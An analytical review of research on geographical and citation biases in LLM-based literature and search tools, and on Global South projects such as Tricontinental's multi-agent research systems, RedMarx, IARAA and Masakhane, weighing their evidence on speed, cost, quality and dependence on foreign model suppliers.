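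Their results by name also don't fit a simple pattern of Western bias. The models overrepresented names that software classed as White and underrepresented Asian names, but most also slightly overrepresented Black and Latino names. The software inferred these American categories from names alone, so a "Black" name could belong to someone in Lagos or Chicago.

Other studies found little or no bias against poorer countries. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) compared papers suggested by three LLMs with real data. The LLMs' suggestions had a slightly higher share of authors from developing countries, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study also found no preference for highly cited papers, although several larger studies have, so its test may have been too weak to detect either bias. A literature review in *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) concludes that LLM-generated references show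 less country bias than human ones, or even slightly correct it, but favor highly cited work more strongly.

LLMs may even widen the range of authors a scholar reads. In *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), six LLMs replaced citations in 1,746 papers on language technology. They cited too many popular and older papers, but they also chose authors further from the writer's circle of collaborators. This could help a good researcher in Kampala whom nobody at a famous laboratory knows, though much less if the researcher's paper had few citations. The study measured how closely authors were connected through co-authorship, not whether they worked in different countries.

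The direction of any geographical bias may also depend on the model. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) told LLMs to act as a professor who could give only one person access to a paywalled article, a restricted dataset or a CV. Small, openly available models favoured researchers from the Global North. Large models favoured those from the Global South, apparently because their countries were poorer. Granting access is a different task from recommending an expert, but the reversal suggests that results from small models may not apply to large ones.

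The evidence is therefore much stronger for a bias towards highly cited work than for a separate bias against poorer countries. The two biases need different remedies. Telling a model to ignore nationality would not help an African study whose only disadvantage is a low citation count. Asking for recent or little-cited work might help, though a model relying on memory would probably invent more references.

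### What a live search changes

Most current chatbots can search the web, and Ochiel's results reflect what users see when a chatbot does so. The model rewrites a question as one or more queries and sends them to a search engine, which returns a ranked list of pages. The model then selects some of them and writes an answer from those. A local report can be missing from the answer because the search engine never indexed it or ranked it too low, or because the model selected other sources.

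The University of Cape Town's *Making African AI Visible* (2025) describes a seminar in which AI researcher Chris Emezue gave an example of the first problem. Someone had published 1,820 lines of translations in Ibibio, a Nigerian language, years earlier as a Google Sheets document. Yet a Google search for an Ibibio machine translation dataset tends to return the answer that no widely recognized one exists. A report that a Chadian charity shares only as a scanned file or a Facebook post could be just as hard to find.

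Researchers need to put the same questions to AI tools and ordinary search engines to see how much AI adds to the faults of search. Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Web search in Latin America*, did this with 1,901 news events in nine countries, including Brazil, Peru and Haiti. They sent questions about each event to three search engines (Google, Bing and Yahoo) and four AI models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Grok 3 and Perplexity Sonar). They also varied the language of the question and the user's apparent location.

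For people searching in their own country and language, only 41.3 per cent of the news sources from search engines were domestic. Among the LLMs, the share was 3.6 percentage points lower for GPT and 11.6 points lower for Perplexity. Most of the dependence on foreign sources was therefore already present in ordinary search. Google returned the fewest domestic sources of the three search engines, and when the researchers compared the LLMs with Google alone, GPT's shortfall was no longer statistically significant.

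AI systems generally cited more domestic sources for countries with more registered national web addresses, such as those ending in .br for Brazil. Only Brazil and Argentina averaged more than 50 per cent domestic sources with every system. This resembles the contrast between Kenya and Congo in Ochiel's study, although Kerche and colleagues studied news and Ochiel studied humanitarian reports, where UN agencies are among the largest publishers.

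When asked in English about events within a single country, however, all four LLMs drew on a narrower set of news outlets than the search engines did. Whether they cited more or less domestic news depended on the model and the user's location. The study therefore can't show whether Ochiel would have found more local sources by asking about Congo in French. A researcher should probably try both languages before concluding that no local source exists.

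The models in this comparison are old. For GPT, the researchers could see only the sources it cited, but for the other models they could count every page retrieved. This difference in measurement may explain some of the gap between GPT and Perplexity.

Web search also did little to broaden the range of experts named. Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, repeated the physics test with 22 newer models and turned on web search for two versions of Gemini 2.5. With search on, the names were at least as likely to belong to real physicists, but they were less diverse by gender and ethnicity. Explicitly asking for a diverse list worked better, but it also produced more names that the researchers could not match to a real physicist. The main results do not cover the experts' countries.

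Even when a search returns a wide range of papers, a model's biases can narrow which ones it cites. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) warns that AI literature tools may judge papers by the authors' reputation, the journal or the university instead of the content. Removing those signals may not be enough. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), researchers gave LLMs real titles and abstracts with invented author names, random years and no citation counts. Every model still concentrated its citations on a few papers far more than chance would produce, and did not cite others that had appeared in its input dozens of times. Experts in the field showed no comparable effect.

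The models may have recognized famous papers from their titles, or they may all favor abstracts written in a certain style. If the second explanation is right, an African author could lose citations by writing in a different style, even with a tool that hides names and universities. The experiment did not compare papers by country.

### Regional journals

Much research from Latin America and Africa appears in journals that the main international databases cover poorly. SciELO publishes open-access journals, mostly from Latin America, in Spanish, Portuguese and English. African Journals Online hosts journals published in Africa. Counting how many relevant articles an AI literature tool finds in these collections would be a fair test of it, but nobody appears to have published one.

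How the tools search gives some reason for concern. *Eliot* (2026), a paper on a rival system, explains that Consensus searches a large literature database by keyword and meaning, and that Undermind also follows citations from one paper to another. Such a database search can't find an article missing from the database, however relevant it is. Following citations can lead to an article that the first search missed, but only if other papers in the database cite it or it cites them.

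*Aletheia-Probe* (2026) describes software that combines several sources, including the commercial database Scopus, to judge whether a journal is legitimate. Its developers expect it to return "unknown" more often for genuine regional journals in languages such as Portuguese, Arabic and Indonesian. They tell users to treat that result as a gap in the data, but a hurried reviewer, or an AI system using the software, might exclude the journal. As a partial remedy, the developers let universities add their own regional lists.

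Open access may help SciELO journals get cited. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, between 77 and 92 per cent of the models' genuine references were free to read, compared with 50 to 55 per cent of published research. SciELO articles are also free to read, but few have the hundreds of citations typical of the papers the models chose. Only a direct test could show whether open access or citation count matters more.

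*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) uses a design that would suit such a test. The researchers asked five AI tools, including ChatGPT Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research, to find peer-reviewed articles containing the phrase "Spanish plume", the name of a weather pattern. They already had a benchmark of 102 articles, so they could count what each tool missed. They also tested the effect of access separately, since a tool may miss an article only because it is behind a paywall.

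A test for Africa could use a topic on which librarians had compiled a complete list of articles from both African Journals Online and Scopus. If a tool found 60 per cent of the articles in Scopus and 20 per cent of those only in African Journals Online, researchers could then compare articles with the same language, age and access to help show whether the journal's region mattered or whether the tool had trouble with French, older articles or paywalls. As Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) note in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, audits of scholar recommendations have mostly used English and a single discipline, so they can't answer this question.

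### Missing facts about countries

When users ask for a figure rather than a reading list, a model trained on little text about a country may be unable to provide it. In *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance*, Hung (2026) asked Llama 3 8B for eight statistics on each of 213 countries and territories, such as private investment in AI and the number of AI patents. Of the model's 1,704 answers, 11.4 per cent contained a number or other specific fact, 44.0 per cent were statements that it had no data, and most of the rest were general remarks.

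Hung concludes that the model's knowledge is concentrated in richer countries, but the results are weak evidence for this. The audit did not check whether any of the numbers were correct. It also asked for 2025 figures from a model that Meta had released in April 2024, so any number was at best a forecast or an older figure. A refusal was usually the better answer, and the responses for a country with many refusals may have been more honest than those for a country with many numbers.

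The geographical pattern is also modest. Ten of the 30 countries and territories with the most refusals were in sub-Saharan Africa, compared with about seven expected by chance. The 30 also included Bulgaria, Cyprus and Latvia. Laos, Madagascar and Angola were among the 20 with the highest rates of specific answers, although Angola was also among the 30 with the most refusals. Each country's rate is based on only eight questions, so a single answer changes it by 12.5 percentage points.

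Llama 3 8B is also very small and old by the standards of late 2026, and it had no web search. Small models can have large gaps in other tasks too. *Where Should I Study?* (2025) tested three of them on university recommendations. Llama 3.1 8B covered 48 per cent of the world's countries and Gemma 17.4 per cent, and none of the three represented India. These results matter to a researcher who runs a small model offline, perhaps to protect confidential data, but they are a poor guide to the answers a current chatbot with search would give about Angola. A better audit would compare the model's answers with figures that official sources had published before its training ended.

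## Proposals for research tools directed from the Global South

Some researchers have responded to these faults by building AI tools around their own sources and questions. An ambitious example comes from Tricontinental, a research institute with branches in Argentina, Brazil, India and South Africa. Popular movements guide its work, and it places itself in the tradition of "national liberation Marxism", which it traces to a conference of revolutionary movements in Cuba in 1966.

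Tricontinental's Global South Insights project builds AI systems for social research, and the institute's 2026 study, *AI for Social Science*, makes the case for them. It argues that AI carries the assumptions and priorities of its developers. Models trained mostly on English text from the North may repeat Northern views even when the question is about the South. The study therefore argues that researchers in the South should choose their own questions and frameworks and control the systems they use, which it calls epistemic sovereignty. It considers rejecting Northern technology impractical and recommends adapting it instead.

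The Western tilt in LLMs' default answers supports the first part of this argument. Whether a tool built in the South corrects the problem depends on what its builders change.

### How the systems work

Tricontinental's systems divide a research task among many agents. Each agent is an LLM with its own written instructions, for example to collect budget figures or check another agent's sources. The agents pass their work on as ordinary files, which a researcher can open at any stage.

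The instructions are in plain language, so a political economist can change the method without a programmer. In an example from Tricontinental's *Declarative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a researcher asks for ten years of fiscal data on mining and other extractive industries. She tells the system to check each figure against at least two independent sources and flag any discrepancy above 5 per cent.

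The project has produced more than 40 applications. The table shows four of them, with the institute's own figures.

| System | Subject | Output | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-RAG | Document collections on topics such as political economy and farming | A report on an African country's development strategy | 27 minutes |
| Digital Sovereignty Index | How far a country controls its data, networks and digital skills | 11,000 to 13,000 words on each of the eleven BRICS countries | About 6 hours per country |
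| Regional and Country Studies System | Politics, capital accumulation and dependence on other countries | Reports of 40 to 80 pages with over 3,000 citations | 40 to 60 hours |
| RedMarx | Marxist political economy | Answers with footnotes to chapter and section | 10 to 15 minutes |

The applications draw on a shared platform of 96 datasets from organizations including the United Nations, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. The institute therefore has more control over the analysis than over the data. Tricontinental's *Bandung Circuits*, a page that collects the project's work, also lists an estimate of American military spending and a study of the Second World War.

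*AI for Social Science* does not name the LLMs behind these systems. The project's open-source guide to building them, eXtremeProgramming-cn's *pomasa*, says its authors wrote and tested it mainly with Claude Code, a product of the American company Anthropic, though the guide can also run on other software. skills.sh's *pomasa* (2026), a public directory listing, shows 192 installations, which suggests modest use so far.

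### Speed, cost and quality

Tricontinental says its country reports would take researchers six to twelve months of full-time work, and that the system is 100 to 200 times as fast. The system runs for 40 to 60 hours and the researchers would work roughly 1,000 to 2,000, so it is 17 to 50 times as fast. The ratio reaches 100 to 200 only if the researchers' nights and weekends are counted as working time. Neither figure includes the time people spend preparing the system and reviewing its reports.

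The cost figures are also incomplete. The development strategy report cost $2.91 in computing, and a specialized collection of several thousand documents costs about $200 and takes a week to build. These low figures leave out the experts' salaries. For the Digital Sovereignty Index alone, the team prepared about 188,000 words of reference material.

The evidence on quality is thinner. The index has more than 5,400 assessment criteria, but the system keeps only 400 to 500 pieces of evidence per country. If every criterion applied, each piece would have to cover more than ten on average. The study quotes one outside specialist, Pablo Martinez of the National University of General Sarmiento in Argentina, who called the assessment of Argentina "really insightful work". Argentina does not belong to BRICS, so his comment does not apply to any of the eleven assessments in the table. Tricontinental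 also mentions a favourable external evaluation of its country reports system but does not name the evaluator.

To prevent invented references, the country reports system has 294 automated checkpoints, and the agent that writes a passage never reviews it. Tricontinental says that one finished report had hundreds of endnotes and no fabricated citations. That would be a large improvement on an LLM citing from memory. But a genuine source may not support the sentence that cites it, and two agents running on the same LLM may share a mistaken assumption about a country.

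RedMarx has the most informative test. In an article introducing the system, Chris Wang explains that experts first mapped Marxist concepts and the relations between them. RedMarx uses the map to plan its answer, finds relevant passages in the original works and reads the whole chapter around each one. It then pauses so the researcher can approve or change the direction. In early trials, a simpler version found the right passages but interpreted them so poorly that the experts called its answers shoddy.

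Human evaluators scored four systems on five questions, using 118 pass-or-fail checks for qualities such as precise terminology and depth of analysis.

| System | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| RedMarx, full version | 118 (100%) |
| RedMarx with Kimi K2.5, a cheaper Chinese model | 115 (97.5%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 without access to the texts | 98 (83.1%) |
| Google's NotebookLM | 60 (50.8%) |

RedMarx with a cheap model did better than a leading model without the texts, which suggests that good sources and expert guidance can matter more than the choice of model. The two versions of RedMarx gave 216 references to a named chapter or section, while the other systems gave none.

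The test's design favoured RedMarx, however. Some checks rewarded "dialectical exposition", a style that RedMarx's instructions encourage, and NotebookLM is designed to answer within seconds. Chris Wang works for the project and does not say whether the evaluators knew which system had written each answer. Readers can judge part of the evidence, because the project has published four questions with the answers from RedMarx and a general AI tool.

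### Assumptions chosen on purpose

If every tool carries its makers' assumptions, Tricontinental's tools do too. One example is IARAA, an agroecology chatbot that Brazil's Landless Workers' Movement and the World March of Women developed to help farmers grow food by ecological methods. *IARAA* (Lobo, Veliz and Cruz, 2026) describes how specialists from social movements in every region of Brazil assembled the chatbot's sources, some of which had existed only as oral knowledge.

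IARAA does not recommend pesticides. Xiong points out in *Peasants' AI* that the underlying LLM could easily do so, but that the people who chose IARAA's sources left out material supporting such advice. This choice is reasonable for a movement that wants to spread agroecology, and the movement is open about it. A researcher comparing crop yields with and without pesticides would also need other sources.

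Tricontinental's research systems are meant to be more flexible, and the institute says they can work with Marxist, liberal or realist theory, as the researcher chooses. But several of them start from a shared reference document on Marxist theory. The system used to study war deaths drew its themes from more than 80 historical analyses, ranging from the era of the Comintern (the Moscow-led communist international) to present-day Latin America. Tricontinental says that this presupposes no particular narrative, but a collection with that range probably favours some questions over others.

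Automated checks may not reveal such a preference. In one demonstration, a reader asked for an overview of the technology contest between the United States and China, including China's "manufacturing prowess". The system wrote more than 11,000 words under a title announcing the unravelling of American technological hegemony. Its auditing agent gave full marks for argument and for "Global South perspective", but listed citations that needed further checking. An audit that rewards a perspective can't show whether the evidence led to the conclusion. To find out, researchers could run the same question and sources through the system with a Marxist framework and then a liberal one, and see which findings appear in both results.

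Tricontinental recognizes limits to automation. Its standard framework for country studies has 19 dimensions, but human researchers had to add the legacy of settler colonialism for South Africa. Without that addition, the institute says, the system could have collected any amount of data and still missed what mattered.

### Eight studies of research capacity

Evidence from outside the project is scarce. Wahl, Nassiri-Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for research capacity strengthening*, looked for studies of how AI could help researchers in low- and middle-income countries. They searched for work published from 2000 to 2024 and found 305 papers, of which they kept eight. They wanted studies with primary data, but only two or three of the eight had any (the article gives both numbers):

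- **Environmental impact assessment.** Researchers interviewed practitioners about ChatGPT. The practitioners expected to save time but worried about data quality, plagiarism and a decline in fieldwork.
- **Mexico.** A case study of an alliance between institutions used interviews with project leaders and internal monitoring reports. It described the transfer of AI technology to a university, the training of research groups and early attempts to pass the results on to vulnerable communities.
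- **The Philippines.** A report on five-day workshops in AI and mapping described the participants and the curriculum, and showed that there was demand for training.

The other five were literature reviews and opinion pieces. One, based on the experience of an open-source project, reported that infectious disease laboratories in Africa rarely used AI and suggested that LLMs could make it easier for them to start using it.

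According to Wahl and colleagues, none of the eight reviews measured whether people with AI produced more or better research than people without it, and all eight were at high risk of bias. Their conclusion that the reviews "demonstrate the potential" of AI to transform research capacity is therefore generous, and elsewhere they call for more empirical evidence. The search also ended before any current models appeared, so the results provide little evidence about the benefits of AI today.

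A second review in the same article covered eight earlier reviews on the decolonization of knowledge, which repeatedly called for local leadership and fairer partnerships. Wahl and colleagues add that better skills alone will not change who funds research, sets its agenda or appears as an author. For example, a statistician in Malawi who learns to analyse data faster may still have to work on a question chosen by a donor.

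### An exchange about standards in sociology

Sociologists are debating a less technical answer, which is to agree on standards for their discipline. Ozan Aksoy and three colleagues at European universities proposed three in 2026. The Oxford Department of Sociology's *Sociologists propose three key principles for standards in sociology* lists them as integrating theory with empirical work, practising open science and engaging cautiously with wider social debates. The four want the profession to agree on such basics while leaving room for different questions and methods.

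In *Extending the standards* (2026), Fanqi Zeng of Oxford accepts all three principles but argues that they mainly reflect a European and North American viewpoint. According to the department's summary, *The global south, AI, and the future of sociological research*, Zeng argues that sociologists still produce most theories and datasets in the North and often treat them as universal. Zeng also argues that AI is taking over routine analysis, which leaves people more time to build theories, interpret local contexts and explain causes, and that much of this work is to be done in societies that sociologists have rarely studied.

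Zeng recommends reciprocal collaboration with researchers in the Global South on questions that matter locally, including questions asked out of curiosity. Such collaboration would test theories on more cases and help new methods spread.

Aksoy and colleagues could answer that their standards apply equally in Norway and Bangladesh and do not tell anyone what to study. But a theory tested only in Europe could meet all three standards and still fail in Bangladesh, as psychology's experience with WEIRD samples suggests. The two sides disagree more about what the discipline should emphasize than about what counts as good research.

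Zeng's economic point is only partly right, because cheaper computing lowers one barrier to studying neglected societies but does not cover the cost of interviews. Researchers need recent local surveys to check both satellite maps and synthetic respondents, and funding for some of those surveys has fallen. Zeng puts less weight than Tricontinental on who owns the software and more on who takes part in the research.

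### Data and models from language communities

Language communities have also created data and models that commercial developers neglected. In 2020, Masakhane, a volunteer network, published translation benchmarks for more than 30 African languages. The contributors included people without formal training in the field. South African researchers have built MzansiLM, a language model for their country's languages.

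The hate speech results showed that a small model trained on enough local examples can beat a much larger general one. Collecting those examples takes years of work by people who know the language.

These projects are easier to evaluate than Tricontinental's, because anyone with a set of labelled texts can compare the models' scores. They also leave the choice of theory to the user, so a Marxist, a liberal or a government censor can use a good Hausa classifier.

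### Cost, dependence and control

A tool directed from the South may still depend on companies elsewhere. Two of IARAA's three versions use Anthropic's Claude, and the third uses the Chinese models MiniMax M2.1 and GLM-4.7. The full version of RedMarx must read whole chapters at once, which currently requires a frontier model. If a supplier raises its prices or withdraws a model, a research team's method could stop working or give different results.

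Plain-language instructions reduce this risk because a team can move them to another LLM. Openly available models reduce it further, since an institution can keep a copy and run it on its own computers. But Tricontinental acknowledges that running a model locally takes hardware, reliable electricity and expertise, which the poorest institutions are least likely to have.

Lobo and colleagues see cooperation with China as part of the solution, and describe Chinese AI policy as serving the population and American policy as serving corporations. That is a political judgement, which the performance of Chinese models neither proves nor disproves. In tests of cultural values, Chinese models leaned towards Western values about as much as American ones did. Using them spreads dependence across more suppliers but does not remove the Western assumptions.

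Speakers at a seminar that Global South Insights co-hosted raised similar doubts. In Global South Academic Forum's *Exploring the Digital Breakthrough of the "Global South"* (2026), the journal editor Yu Xiao warns that a country could own all its hardware and software and still lose control if it relied on outside suppliers for updates and repairs. The Indian engineer Bappa Sinha distinguishes the sovereignty of a people from that of its ruling class. India built its own digital payment network, but two American companies control up to 85 per cent of the apps people use to access it. Sinha suspects that many elites want a share of the multinationals' profits more than independence.

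The same objection applies to research tools. Landless workers, large soy farmers and civil servants in Brazil would choose different sources for a farming chatbot, and each group could claim to speak for the country. Tricontinental answers to popular movements, but it has no mandate from everyone in the South. A language project can have the same problem if educated city dwellers decide how to label rural speech.

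Some critics object to the base models themselves. S. K. Das and A. Borhan argue that AI companies have privatized the world's intellectual labour without consent or payment, much as patents privatized South Asian communities' knowledge of plants. Xiong, in *Knowledge Unbound*, disputes parts of their analysis but considers their concern about training data legitimate. A team in São Paulo that builds on such a model benefits from the same appropriation, however good its own sources are.

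Western institutions have tried to include poorer countries in AI development by hiring workers and opening laboratories and data centres there. In *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development* (2021), Chan and colleagues argue that this changes little while the same institutions keep the power to lead development and collect most of the profit. They call for redistributing opportunities to lead AI development.

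By that standard, Tricontinental has shifted some power. It chooses the questions, the sources and the criteria for a good answer, and it can publish without a Northern partner's approval, but it has no say in how Anthropic trains Claude. Masakhane's members control more of the data but still need money and computing power. Whether Zeng's partnerships meet the standard depends on whether the Southern partners can set the question and refuse a project.

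Using an ordinary chatbot is a simpler option than these proposals. It can correct a researcher's English, suggest a statistical test, write code and summarize a report in a language the researcher can't read. *Fault Lines* describes the hope that AI can replace some of the assistants, computing facilities and technical expertise that richer universities can afford, but gives reasons to doubt that it will narrow the gap. Still, a researcher in Kampala can benefit without waiting for the technology's ownership to change, even if colleagues in London benefit more.

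The RedMarx test suggests how to combine the two. Claude alone passed 83 per cent of the checks, so a general tool may be good enough for a first orientation. The added sources and expert guidance mattered most for depth and checkable references. A small university could start by giving a general-purpose LLM a well-chosen collection of local reports, which costs far less than training a model. It should budget mainly for the people who choose the documents and check the answers, and keep the collection in a format it can move to another supplier.
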